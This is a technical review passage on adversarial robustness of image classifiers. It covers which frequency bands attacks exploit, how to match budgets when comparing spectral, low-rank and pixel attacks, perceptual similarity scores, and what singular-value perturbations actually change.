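| ResNet-18 | 90.05 | 46.99 | 85.47 |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.03 | 27.45 | 89.67 |

Networks trained without the high frequencies lost only three to five points of accuracy, but networks trained with them came to depend on them, to widely varying degrees. Filtering the test images lowered VGG-19's accuracy by 28 points and DenseNet-121's by almost 66, although both had been trained on the same images. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the dataset alone determines which frequencies a network is weak to.

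A network can also fail to use information that the data contain. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the low frequencies from MNIST, a ResNet-18 still learned to classify 98.71% of the filtered digits correctly. But networks trained on ordinary MNIST have large margins at high frequencies, so they make little use of the information there. Knowing which frequencies carry information about the labels therefore isn't enough to predict which frequencies a trained model will be weak at.

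In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the perturbations had almost all their energy in the low frequencies, yet the margins grew most in the high frequencies. An artificial dataset suggests how this can happen. Its two classes lie slightly apart in one direction and alternate in wide stripes in another. The network separated the classes by the stripes when the gap in the first direction was very small, but used only the first direction once the gap was a little wider. Small shifts of the training points in one direction had removed a boundary in another. So a developer cannot use the spectrum of the training perturbations alone to tell which frequency bands a model is protected in.

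### Following the model's sensitivity

Huang, Lin and colleagues, in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, give the model a larger role in determining the weak frequencies. They trained ResNet-18 networks either on ordinary images, on low-pass images or adversarially with PGD. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent. The two middle columns are for clean test images reduced to the lowest 16 or 8 of the 32 Fourier frequencies in each direction.

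| Training | Clean images | Lowest 16 | Lowest 8 | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.43 | 46.71 | 17.93 | 0.00 |
| Low-pass | 92.03 | 91.45 | 45.29 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial | 81.98 | 78.63 | 57.82 | 51.69 |

Both the low-pass model and the adversarially trained model rely mainly on low frequencies, but only the adversarially trained model resists PGD. Filtering out high frequencies therefore moves the weakness without removing it. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, the average spectrum of PGD perturbations against the low-pass models shows the outline of the square of frequencies that the training filter kept.

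Huang and colleagues' sensitivity hypothesis is that a white-box attack concentrates on the frequency bands where the model is most sensitive. They tested it by filtering finished PGD perturbations and adding what remained to clean images. Against undefended models, the high-frequency part did more damage on CIFAR-10, and the low-frequency part did more on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are the same size, which is further evidence against image size as the explanation. Against the low-pass and adversarially trained models, most of the damage came from the low frequencies, although on TinyImageNet the high frequencies still did some damage to the adversarially trained model.

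They then compared these results with single-wave sensitivity maps like those Yin and colleagues use. The TinyImageNet model was most sensitive to low-frequency waves, as the hypothesis predicts, and so were the low-pass and adversarially trained models. These waves are not tuned to the model, so the agreement does not merely reflect how PGD works. But the agreement is only rough, because the undefended CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models were both sensitive to low and high frequencies, yet the two datasets gave opposite results in the filtering test.

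Huang and colleagues also built a defence that raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Auto-attack from 48.19% to 50.02%. This gain is little evidence for or against the hypothesis, because the defence penalises the difference between the Fourier transforms of the network's outputs for clean and attacked images and doesn't analyse the frequencies of the images themselves.

### Transformers

Every image classifier in these three studies was a convolutional network. Vision transformers instead cut a picture into patches and process each patch using information from all the others. Chen and colleagues found a low-frequency weakness in transformers but not in ordinary convolutional networks, which suggests that architecture is also a cause.

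That comparison has a problem, which also appears in a disagreement about TinyImageNet. Chen and colleagues find that the damage to convolutional networks is in the middle and high frequencies on that dataset too, while Huang and colleagues find mostly low-frequency damage. The reason may be that Chen and colleagues filtered the image together with the perturbation. According to Huang and colleagues, an undefended ResNet-18 classifies only 2.98% of clean TinyImageNet pictures correctly when it sees only the lowest 16 of 64 frequencies. An attack can hardly reduce accuracy further, so any low-frequency damage would not show up in the results. If transformers classify heavily blurred pictures more accurately, they have more accuracy to lose, and some of the apparent difference between architectures would come from the test.

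Swapping frequency bands between clean and attacked images avoids the problem, because the network's input always includes every band. Chen and colleagues did this for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell gradually as they swapped in more of the attacked image's frequencies. They report no such test for transformers.

A different kind of attack gives similar evidence. The phase of each wave in an image determines where its crests fall. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a survey of transformer failures, describes frequency-selective attacks in which changes to phase hurt three vision transformers more than they hurt ResNets. It attributes this to the transformers' reliance on low-frequency phase. I think architecture is probably a third factor, though the size of its effect is unclear.

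### Frequency shortcuts

If attacks target the frequencies a model relies on, classes that the model recognises from very few frequencies should be easy to attack. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, looked for such classes. They call a small set of frequencies a shortcut if the model can recognise most images of a class from that set alone.

There are far too many possible sets to test them all, so they search in stages. They divide the spectrum into large patches, draw random selections containing 60% of them, and keep the selections on which the model has the lowest loss for a given class. They repeat this with smaller patches inside the surviving selections, and after six stages about 5% of the frequencies remain. All four ImageNet models they examined, two of them convolutional networks, had learned shortcuts, which mostly corresponded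 to textures. In an extreme case, a ResNet-18 recognised 66% of ordinary pictures of window screens and 94% of the same pictures reduced to the shortcut frequencies.

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio then attacked the models with a one-step gradient attack and an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The classes with shortcuts withstood the attack better than the others, contrary to the simple prediction, and the model with the most shortcuts was the most robust. They suggest that small adversarial noise barely disturbs textures.

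This result complicates the view, but the test was mild. It used a one-step attack, which is weak, and the shortcut classes were generally easier for the models even before the attack. More importantly, a model may rely heavily on a frequency and still have a distant decision boundary there if the classes differ strongly enough at that frequency. An attack confined to the shortcut frequencies would distinguish reliance from weakness, but the 2025 experiments do not include one.

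### What the view predicts for spectral attacks

A spectral attack should reveal a weakness that a pixel attack misses only if training has left a frequency band unprotected and the pixel attack doesn't reach that band. The second condition is hard to meet on a known model, and to that extent this view matches the sceptics'. When Maiya and colleagues gave too little weight to high frequencies on CIFAR-10, or to low frequencies on ImageNet, the model's overall robust accuracy fell, so the loss of protection could be detected without an attack aimed at the neglected band.

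The 64-model grid suggests that training in one frequency band often leaves another exposed. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) offer less direct support in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*. They fine-tuned a transformer on blurred or noisy photographs, and training on either kind of damage brought almost no benefit on the other. But the experiment involved no attacker, and the two kinds of damage do not correspond to two bands, since blur removes high frequencies and random noise adds energy at all frequencies.

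The view makes no comparable prediction about singular values. A cosine wave is the same pattern in every picture, so a network can learn to use or ignore it, and an experimenter can flip or filter it across a whole dataset. The tenth rank-one pattern of one photograph has no particular relation to the tenth pattern of another, so a claim that training leaves certain ranks unprotected would need separate evidence.

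The clearest differences should appear when an attacker builds a perturbation on one model and uses it on another that was trained differently. On CIFAR-10, an undefended model is weakest at high frequencies and an adversarially trained one at low frequencies, so restricting the perturbation to low frequencies should help it transfer from the first to the second. On ImageNet, both models are weak in the low to middle range, so the benefit should be smaller. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker found a benefit on ImageNet. Low-frequency attacks did worse in their CIFAR-10 experiment, but it didn't test transfer because they attacked the defended model directly. Running the transfer test on both datasets with the same pixel budget would show whether the benefit is larger on CIFAR-10, as this view implies.

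## Whether the compared attacks have equal budgets

Many published comparisons don't use the same pixel budget for both attacks, and the winner often depends on how the researchers matched the budgets. On adversarially trained models, LoRa-PGD loses to PGD when their perturbations have the same L2 norm but wins when they have the same nuclear norm. Kouni and colleagues matched their Gabor-frame budget to a pixel budget by volume, which allows the Gabor-frame attack to make much larger changes to single pixels.

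The same problem arises without any spectral attack. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) tests a substitute for adversarial training on handwritten digits. The substitute performs about as well as PGD training at small L2 budgets but worse at L-infinity budgets of 0.01 or more. The paper notes that an L-infinity limit of $\epsilon$ on these 28-by-28 images allows an L2 norm of up to $28\epsilon$, so the L-infinity test is much harsher than an L2 test with the same numerical budget.

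### Converting the nuclear norm

Let $D$ be a perturbation of one colour channel, with rank $r$ and singular values $s_1,\dots,s_r$. Write $\|D\|_F$ for its L2 norm and $\|D\|_*$ for its nuclear norm. Squaring the nuclear norm gives

$$\|D\|_*^2=\Big(\sum_i s_i\Big)^2=\sum_i s_i^2+2\sum_{i<j}s_is_j\ \ge\ \sum_i s_i^2=\|D\|_F^2$$

because singular values are never negative. The two norms are equal only when $D$ has a single pattern. For the other direction, apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the singular values and a list of $r$ ones:

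$$\|D\|_*=\sum_i 1\cdot s_i\ \le\ \sqrt{\sum_i 1^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}=\sqrt r\,\|D\|_F$$

Here the two sides are equal only when all the singular values are the same. Together,

$$\|D\|_F\le\|D\|_*\le\sqrt r\,\|D\|_F$$

Suppose the pixel attack spreads an L2 norm of 0.5 evenly over all 32 patterns in one 32-by-32 channel, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. The table compares this attack with two rank-3 perturbations. The last column gives the root-mean-square change per pixel, in brightness steps out of 255.

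| Perturbation | Each singular value | L2 norm | Nuclear norm | Typical pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rank | 0.088 | 0.50 | 2.83 | 4.0 |
| Rank 3, same L2 norm | 0.289 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 4.0 |
| Rank 3, same nuclear norm | 0.943 | 1.63 | 2.83 | 13.0 |

Matching the nuclear norm makes the low-rank perturbation 3.3 times larger in L2, or $\sqrt{32/3}$. (In LoRa-PGD the limit of 0.5 covers all three channels together, so each channel gets less, but the ratio is the same.)

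The spectrum of a real PGD perturbation isn't flat, so the true factor is smaller. Savostianova and colleagues don't report that factor. They chart the average nuclear norm of the PGD perturbations but don't give the L2 norm of the low-rank perturbations that they scale up to match it.

Measurements in *SRAP*, the study of face-swap protection, give a rough idea of the size. In its PGD perturbations of ten face photographs, each 512 pixels square, the first pattern holds 6.9% of the energy, the first 20 hold 58.5%, the first 50 hold 83.2% and the first 100 hold 94.2%. Since singular values never increase down the list, these shares imply that if the whole perturbation has an L2 norm of 1, the first 50 values add up to between about 4.1 and 6.1, and the other 462 to between about 2.6 and 7.3.

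Suppose an attacker keeps the first 50 patterns and scales them up to the original nuclear norm. Writing $D_r$ for the part kept, the L2 norm changes by the factor

$$\kappa=\frac{\|D\|_*}{\|D_r\|_*}\cdot\frac{\|D_r\|_F}{\|D\|_F}$$

With the shares above, $\kappa$ is between about 1.3 and 2.5, compared with 3.2 for a flat spectrum. This estimate treats the averages over ten images as one typical spectrum. The task and image size also differ from those in the LoRa-PGD experiments, and the sign steps in *SRAP* probably flatten the spectrum. $\kappa$ may be even lower on adversarially trained classifiers, because PGD perturbations for these classifiers have a smaller nuclear norm for the same L2 norm.

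### How much credit the spectrum deserves

A single low-rank step that keeps a share $E$ of the gradient's energy raises the loss, to first order, $\sqrt E$ times as much as a full gradient step of equal L2 norm. Making the low-rank step $\kappa$ times larger changes this ratio to $\kappa\sqrt E$. Since $\sqrt E$ is at most 1, the low-rank step can raise the loss more than the full gradient step only if it is larger.

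An advantage of this kind would appear even if the gradient had no structure. In a large square matrix of independent random numbers, the largest tenth of the singular values holds about 31% of the energy, so $\sqrt E$ is about 0.56. Matching the nuclear norm makes the truncated step's L2 norm about 2.7 times the full step's. The truncated step therefore gains about 1.5 times as much as the full step.

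The published runs fit this account. On the Rice2020 model, PGD changed 30.2% of labels. Low-rank attacks with three patterns per channel changed 24.8% when their L2 norm matched PGD's, and 49.2% when their nuclear norm did. The two low-rank runs used the same rank, model and number of steps, but the perturbation was larger in the second.

In L2 terms, the equal-nuclear-norm result does not support a separate spectral weakness. It shows only that perturbations made of a few patterns are nearly as strong as PGD per unit of L2 norm, which makes them efficient when the nuclear norm is the limit. The missing control is PGD with its L2 budget raised to the L2 norm that the low-rank attack reached.

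Reporting the L2 norm afterwards doesn't equalise the budgets either. *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* claims near-zero accuracy on an adversarially trained ImageNet model with half the L2 norm of attacks such as PGD, but an L-infinity limit gives an attacker no reason to keep the L2 norm small. In the later ImageNet runs by Kazemi and colleagues, PGD with a limit of 4/255 averaged an L2 norm of 5.90, 97% of the largest value possible under that limit.

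Comparing single steps gives an estimate of how much L2 norm an L-infinity attack wastes. A step of L2 norm $e$ that changes all $n$ numbers by the same amount gains $e\|g\|_1/\sqrt n$, where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. The best step of the same L2 norm gains $e\|g\|_2$, where $\|g\|_2$ is the gradient's L2 norm. If the gradient entries followed a normal distribution, the first gain would be 80% of the second, and the L-infinity attack would need 25% more L2 norm for the same effect. The gap would be wider if a few pixels dominated the gradient. Any L2 attack, whatever its rank, could therefore achieve some of the reported saving.

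### A limit on each frequency coefficient

Frequency budgets can hide a larger mismatch between attacks. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain*, Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary convolutional networks with versions whose first layers they had replaced with a fixed cosine transform of 8-by-8-pixel blocks. They attacked both with 100 steps of PGD, once with a limit of 0.003 per pixel and once with 0.003 per frequency coefficient.

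On a ten-class selection from ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-18 kept 57.6% accuracy under the pixel attack and 0% under the frequency attack. The version with the cosine layer kept 67.2% and 5.6%, respectively. The attacks had unequal budgets, so these large gaps don't show that the frequency attack is stronger at the same budget. Liao and colleagues report that the frequency limit allowed pixel values to change by up to 0.122, or about 31 brightness steps, while the pixel limit was 0.003, which is less than one step.

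The factor of 41 between the two limits seems to have two causes. The first is that the cosine transform preserves the L2 norm but not the L-infinity norm. Each pixel is a weighted sum of the 64 cosine coefficients in its block, and the absolute weights add up to about 7. If every coefficient changes by 0.003 and all the changes push a pixel in the same direction, that pixel changes by about 0.021.

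The second cause is the units of the limit. Liao and colleagues give it as 0.003 "of the frequency range", which presumably means a fraction of the coefficients' spread rather than an absolute amount. A range about six units wide would explain the rest of the factor.

The attacked images were also easy to detect. The cosine coefficients of a natural image cluster around zero. Sign steps push many of them to the positive or negative limit, which splits the cluster into two peaks. Liao and colleagues counted the coefficients in five intervals between −3 and 3 and trained a decision tree, a simple classifier, on the counts. It detected every attacked image across all models and datasets.

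The perfect score came from software rather than people. Pixel attacks also left a trace, since they flattened the central cluster, so the score isn't evidence that frequency attacks are more conspicuous. An attacker who limited the L2 norm of the coefficients would have no reason to push so many of them to the same two values and might escape this detector. Liao and colleagues illustrate visibility to people with an example picture at a limit of 0.01, where the frequency attack leaves a periodic pattern that is more noticeable than the pixel attack's changes.

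### The reply that pixel norms don't measure visibility

Defenders of spectral attacks can accept all these conversions and still object to measuring budgets by squared pixel differences. A budget is meant to keep a perturbation inconspicuous, and people don't judge pictures that way. Savostianova and colleagues note that a perturbation can be small in one norm and still visible because it is large in another. *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* drops the requirement that a change be invisible. Its nuclear-norm perturbations blur the picture, and the paper argues that a viewer may mistake the blur for an ordinary alteration. It also cites a behavioural study in which pixel norms failed to match human perception.

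The objection to pixel norms is sound, but it doesn't make the nuclear norm a better measure. Brightening one row of a 32-by-32 channel by 1/32, or about eight brightness steps, adds a faint horizontal line. This change has rank one, so its L2 norm and nuclear norm are both 0.18. Brightening the 32 diagonal pixels by the same amount also gives an L2 norm of 0.18, but the nuclear norm is 1, the same as for brightening the entire channel by that amount. A viewer would hardly find the diagonal line nearly six times as visible as the horizontal one, or as visible as a change to the entire channel.

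The LoRa-PGD evidence on visibility is weak because it consists of sample CIFAR-10 images attacked on one model, with no raters and no perceptual score. At these perturbation sizes, a casual viewer may not be able to tell the attacks apart. An L2 norm of 0.5 spread over a CIFAR-10 image is a typical change of 2.3 brightness steps. A norm 3.3 times as large is a typical change of 7.5 steps, still below the usual L-infinity limit of eight.

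Automatic scores allow a more careful comparison. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and a score of 1 means the images are identical. LPIPS compares the activations that two images produce inside a trained network, and a score of 0 means they are identical. The best perceptual evidence for singular-value attacks still comes from Kazemi and colleagues, who reported an SSIM of 0.99, against 0.89 for Auto-attack. However, the pixel attack again had an L-infinity limit, which forces changes into smooth areas where noise is easy to see.

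*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares an 8/255 attack with harmless edits of the same pictures. The attacked images had a mean SSIM of 0.892 and a mean LPIPS of 0.067. Saving the pictures as nearly lossless JPEGs gave an LPIPS of 0.006. Cropping two pixels and resizing scored worse than the attack on both measures, with an LPIPS of 0.074. A person comparing the pictures might overlook a two-pixel crop, so a poor score doesn't prove that a change is conspicuous. Still, the paper describes the attack as visible on close inspection in a minority of cases.

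Perceptual scores can also reverse a ranking by L2 norm. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares black-box attacks, none of them with a spectral budget. Against a vision transformer, a rival attack that minimises the L2 norm had an SSIM of 0.992 and an LPIPS of 0.022, while the paper's own attack had 0.996 and 0.010. The differences are small, but comparing perceptual scores in this way would suit spectral attacks. The paper also reports success rates that count only images with an SSIM of at least 0.99, so an attack can't raise its rate by making large, visible perturbations.

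The most useful human evidence is still the rating test by Wang and colleagues. Volunteers saw each attacked picture beside the original for two seconds, with 50 images sampled per attack. The study tested the uniform pixel attack, the frequency attack, and a pixel attack that allows larger changes in textured regions than in smooth ones. This third attack is a necessary control for the argument about frequencies. The table gives average ratings out of 5, with success rates approximately matched within each row.

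| Underlying attack | Uniform pixel limit | Pixel limit by visibility | Frequency limit by visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 1.79 | 2.88 | 3.79 |
| Momentum | 2.12 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| Varied-input | 2.15 | 3.15 | 3.58 |

Placing pixel changes where people notice them less, without using frequencies, produced 55% to 70% of the improvement. The frequency version added another 0.4 to 0.9 points, which is evidence for the defenders' reply. However, Wang and colleagues used only ten volunteers and don't report the spread of the ratings.

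Wang and colleagues matched image quality using FSIMc, an automatic score based on edges and other local features, and found that the frequency attacks' success rates rose by 10 to 13 percentage points. The choice of score probably affects this gain. For the varied-input attack, visibility limits on pixels improved FSIMc by a third as much as the frequency version did, but improved a multi-scale version of SSIM by 57% as much. Matching on the second score might therefore have left a smaller advantage. Wang and colleagues also didn't match the two visibility-limited attacks directly with each other.

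No comparison from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested spectral and pixel attacks on classifiers at matched perceptual distance. The closest model for such a test is Shirian and Vadaei's work on pixel attacks that limit the sum of the absolute changes. They compare attacks with and without a cap on single changes. Because an attack may use less than its budget, they record the size of each successful capped perturbation and use it as the limit when they rerun the uncapped attack on the same image. The two attacks still distributed the change differently after this matching. They measure LPIPS separately, on images where both attacks succeed, and don't treat a lower distance as proof that people can't see the change.

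Comparing attacks at equal visibility measures which one does more damage before someone notices. A spectral attack could do more damage in that comparison and still exploit the same weakness as a pixel attack, because a pixel attacker could adopt the same visibility limits.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. *Name the norm and its units.* Say whether the limit covers one channel or all three, and whether a coefficient limit is an absolute amount or a fraction of a range.

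2. *Report the size each attack actually reached.* Give the L2 norm, the largest pixel change and, for low-rank attacks, the nuclear norm of the finished perturbations, after clipping to valid pixel values.

3. *Rerun the pixel attack at the spectral attack's size.* Do this image by image, in L2 and in L-infinity, and plot success over a range of sizes. A single budget can hide a crossing, or a point where every attack already succeeds.

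4. *Give both searches the same effort.* Use the same number of gradient evaluations and restarts, and enforce the limits during the search. In one of Shirian and Vadaei's tests on a vision transformer, tightening the cap on single changes raised the success rate from 63.5% to 67.25%. A stricter limit can't create new perturbations, so the looser search had missed some.

5. *Test visibility separately.* Use more than one perceptual score, with harmless edits such as a small crop for scale, and ask people who don't know which attack made which picture. Include a pixel attack with visibility limits of its own.

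## Whether low rank means structure

Matching budgets does not show what a low-rank attack changes in a picture. LoRa-PGD limits only the rank of the perturbation, which does not determine which singular values of the image will change. Savostianova and colleagues nevertheless write that it attacks "specific most relevant singular values" of the image. An attack aimed at the leading singular values would alter the structure of most photographs, because those values carry the main shapes.

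### Three matrices with singular values

Researchers apply the term "singular values" to three different matrices. The sizes below are for a network that sorts 224-by-224-pixel images into 1,000 classes.

| Matrix | Size | What its leading singular vectors describe |
|---|---|---|
| One colour channel of the image | 224 × 224 | Patterns that hold most of the picture's energy |
| One colour channel of the perturbation | 224 × 224 | Patterns that hold most of the change |
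| The model's Jacobian | 1,000 × 150,528 | Whole-image changes that move the class scores most |

The model's Jacobian is a table with one row per class and one column per number in the image. Each entry is the rate at which a class's score changes as that number increases. Each right singular vector of the Jacobian is a list of 150,528 numbers, and the image formed by reshaping it can have any rank.

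A classifier with a low-rank Jacobian can still have a full-rank optimal perturbation. Suppose the classifier's only score is the sum of the diagonal pixels in a 4-by-4 image. Its Jacobian has one row and therefore rank one. The best L2 perturbation darkens the four diagonal pixels equally, which makes it a full-rank matrix.

Some attacks use the Jacobian's singular vectors directly. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) presents RisingAttacK, which forces a network's top predictions into an order the attacker chooses. It builds the perturbation from right singular vectors of a Jacobian restricted to the target ranking. On four ImageNet networks, with rankings of up to 30 classes, it beat the previous best method.

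An earlier attack used the Jacobian of a hidden layer, which records how the layer's outputs respond to the pixels. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one perturbation $v$ that disturbs a layer on many images at once. They generalised the singular vector to other norms:

$$\max_{\|v\|_p=1}\|Jv\|_q$$

With $p$ and $q$ both equal to 2, this gives the ordinary leading singular vector. They set $p$ to infinity and $q$ to 10, which makes their algorithm keep only the signs at each step, so the perturbation changes every number by the full limit of 10 brightness steps. Built from just 64 images, the attack changed VGG-19's answer on 60% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50's on 44%. A layer's largest singular value did not reliably predict success. Within VGG-19, a layer with a value of 785 produced the 60% result,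 while one with a value of 3,064 produced 52%. Neither the attack nor its success depends on the perturbation having low rank as an image.

Liu and colleagues conflate the three matrices, drawing a conclusion about the perturbation from a proof about the Jacobian and histograms of the image. They also cite the proof to justify storing each channel of the perturbation as two thin matrices, which would save memory in adversarial training. But a limit of 1,000 directions, one per class, doesn't limit the rank of a 224-by-224 matrix, so the proof doesn't support the proposal. It may still work, since in their separate truncation test, a fifth of the patterns nearly sufficed.

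### A few patterns can move every singular value

Let $D$ be the perturbation of a channel $X$, whose singular vectors are $u_i$ and $v_i$, and define

$$M_{ij}=u_i^TDv_j$$

The matrix $M$ describes the perturbation in the image's own patterns and has the same L2 norm as $D$. For a small perturbation, the new singular values are

$$\hat s_i\approx s_i+u_i^TDv_i=s_i+M_{ii}$$

The singular value $s_i=u_i^TXv_i$ is stationary with respect to $u_i$ and $v_i$, so rotating these vectors slightly changes it only to second order. To first order, therefore, only the diagonal entries of $M$ shift the singular values, while the off-diagonal entries rotate the singular vectors.

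If the perturbation is a single pattern, $D=t\,ab^T$, the $i$-th singular value changes by about $t\,(u_i\cdot a)(b\cdot v_i)$. The attacker must choose $a=u_1$ and $b=v_1$ to change only the first singular value. Almost any other choice changes many singular values.

A second result limits how far they can go. Weyl's inequality, in its general form, states that $s_{i+j-1}(A+B)\le s_i(A)+s_j(B)$. A perturbation of rank $r$ has $s_{r+1}(D)=0$, so setting $A=X$, $B=D$ and $j=r+1$ gives $s_{i+r}(X+D)\le s_i(X)$. The same step applied to $X=(X+D)+(-D)$ gives the reverse bound, and together they read

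$$s_{i+r}(X)\le s_i(X+D)\le s_{i-r}(X)$$

where the right-hand part needs $i>r$. This is the interlacing bound. Under a rank-one perturbation of any size, each singular value except the largest must stay between its old neighbours. The largest can grow without limit. Nothing in the bound stops all of them from moving at once.

For example, suppose a 4-by-4 image has 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Those four numbers are its singular values. Brightening every pixel by 0.025 is a rank-one perturbation.

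| Singular value | Before | After | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.400 | 0.439 | 0.039 | 10% |
| Second | 0.300 | 0.325 | 0.025 | 8% |
| Third | 0.200 | 0.220 | 0.020 | 10% |
| Fourth | 0.100 | 0.116 | 0.016 | 16% |

All four singular values rise, although the perturbation has only one pattern. The first-order formula predicts an increase of 0.025 in each. The first value changes most in absolute terms and the last changes most in relative terms, so charts of absolute and relative change would give different impressions of where the perturbation acts.

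LoRa-PGD follows the loss gradient and never computes the image's singular vectors, so no step directs the perturbation toward the image's leading patterns. Its final clamp to valid pixel values can also raise the perturbation's rank, a side effect that *SRAP* acknowledges for its own clipping.

The loss gradient might still point towards the leading patterns by itself. The share of the perturbation's energy in the top-left $k$-by-$k$ block of $M$ would measure this. A perturbation unrelated to the image would have about $(k/n)^2$ of its energy there, or 0.9% for the first three patterns of a 32-by-32 channel. Savostianova and colleagues do not report this share, so their remark about the most relevant singular values is a conjecture.

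### Rank, frequency and shape

Low rank does not imply low frequency either. A 4-by-4 checkerboard is the product of one column and one row:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&1&-1\\-1&1&-1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\-1&1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\\1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

A checkerboard has rank one, yet it has the highest Fourier frequency the grid can represent. A diagonal line of four equal pixels in a 4×4 image has four equal singular values and therefore full rank. Its cosine transform is also a diagonal line, with a quarter of the energy at each of four frequencies from the lowest to the highest.

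Low frequency does imply low rank. Jere and colleagues show that an image that keeps only a $k$-by-$k$ block of low frequencies has rank at most $k$, because the block has at most $k$ nonzero rows and transforming it back to pixels cannot increase its rank. The low-frequency attack of Guo, Frank and Weinberger, which uses a 28-by-28 block on ImageNet, is therefore also a low-rank attack, with rank at most 28 out of a possible 224 in each channel. An advantage for low-frequency perturbations cannot by itself show that frequency, rather than rank, is responsible. An advantage for low-rank perturbations is even weaker evidence about frequency, because they may contain high frequencies.

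Rank also doesn't match what a person would call structure. A picture that is black above a horizontal edge and white below it has rank one. Tilting the edge to 45 degrees makes the rank full, although on a 4-by-4 grid the first pattern still holds 83% of the energy. Shuffling the rows of a photograph destroys the shapes in it but leaves its singular values unchanged, because the shuffle only reorders the entries of the $u_i$. A picture's arrangement is in its singular vectors, so low rank alone does not explain why some nuclear-norm perturbations tend to gather on the main object. That tendency depends on where their patterns lie.

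Rank and frequency are nevertheless correlated in actual perturbations. *SRAP* measured this on its PGD perturbations of face photographs. It divided each perturbation into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, took the cosine transform of each block, and counted a frequency as high if the standard JPEG table rounds it coarsely. The last column below is derived from the others.

| Leading patterns kept | Share of all energy | High-frequency share of the kept part | High-frequency share of the rest | Kept part's share of all high-frequency energy |
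|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 12.1% | 44.4% | about 2% |
| 20 | 58.5% | 22.2% | 70.1% | about 31% |
| 50 | 83.2% | 31.2% | 93.1% | about 62% |
| 100 | 94.2% | 38.3% | 99.1% | about 86% |

The patterns after the first 50 are almost entirely high-frequency, but the first 50 hold so much more energy that they also contain most of the high-frequency energy. Truncation therefore smooths a perturbation only partly. The paper states that rank and spatial frequency are distinct and that no monotonic relation between them holds in general.

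The correlation matters when images are compressed. JPEG compression weakened the protection from a full PGD perturbation by 21.8%, compared with 9.0% for *SRAP*'s method at rank 50 and 1.7% at rank 10. JPEG removes mainly high frequencies, so the simplest explanation is that the low-rank versions contained less high-frequency content. However, the low-rank versions are made of the perturbation's own patterns, and the measurements do not show how these align with the leading patterns of the faces.

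### What networks learn from the leading patterns

The truncation experiments of Jere and colleagues ask a different question, namely which of the image's own patterns a network needs. Adversarially trained networks did better than ordinary ones on heavily truncated images. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's accuracy levels off at about rank 15, compared with about 100 on ImageNet. (Their pseudocode compares each answer with the model's own answer on the full image, which would give every model a perfect score at full rank. They report lower full-rank accuracy for the adversarially trained networks, so the curves presumably use the true labels.)

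They interpret the difference as reliance on leading patterns that people can see. But low-rank images are also blurry, and adversarially trained networks generally do better on blurred images. Huang and colleagues found a similar advantage on CIFAR-10 when they removed high frequencies without directly changing rank. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by comparing a truncated image with a low-pass image that keeps the same energy.

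In another experiment, Jere and colleagues trained networks only on truncated images and tested them on full ones. They then attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD at an L-infinity budget of 4/255 to make them predict a particular wrong label. The table gives percentages.

| Training images | Accuracy on full images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full rank | 95.21 | 99.93 |
| CIFAR-10, rank 10 | 94.90 | 99.43 |
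| CIFAR-10, rank 5 | 91.54 | 99.27 |
| ImageNet, full rank | 78.35 | 95.87 |
| ImageNet, rank 100 | 73.99 | 81.81 |
| ImageNet, rank 50 | 70.16 | 73.99 |
| ImageNet, rank 30 | 69.07 | 73.19 |

If the weakness came from trailing patterns that a network had learned to use, training without those patterns should remove much of it. Attack success falls by more than 20 points on ImageNet but hardly at all on CIFAR-10, even though the CIFAR-10 training images had no more than five patterns per channel. An attacker can add any pattern, and a network trained without a kind of pattern has not necessarily learned to ignore it. Jere and colleagues also say that adversarial training protects better than low-rank training does.

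They also did the reverse, training CIFAR-10 networks on images without their leading patterns. With the first three removed, accuracy on full images was 28.02%, compared with 10% for chance. They take this as a sign that the remaining patterns contain features that generalise. With the first ten removed, accuracy was 11.19%, so the patterns after the tenth taught the network almost nothing it could apply to full images. This does not prove those patterns useless, because leading patterns absent from the training images dominated the test images.

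### Leading or trailing singular values?

Published claims about which singular values an attack changes conflict with each other, sometimes within one paper. Savostianova and colleagues say in their introduction that PGD mostly affects the "lower part" of the image's spectrum, which is hard to reconcile with their later remark about the most relevant singular values. Kumar found that an attack on a handwritten "2" changed the small singular values most, from about the fifth onwards.

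Both observations are about relative change, which exaggerates changes to small singular values, as it does for small cosine coefficients. Kumar reaches the same conclusion from the first-order formula.

Absolute changes avoid this distortion but need a baseline. If every number in a 32-by-32 channel moves up or down at random by 8/255, a large, well-separated singular value shifts by about 0.03, the typical size of one entry of $M$. The first-order formula fails for singular values near zero, which take on the singular values of the noise itself, up to about 0.35. Random noise therefore moves the trailing singular values further than the leading ones, in both absolute and relative terms. To show that an attack targets either end of the spectrum, a researcher has to compare it with random noise of the same size.

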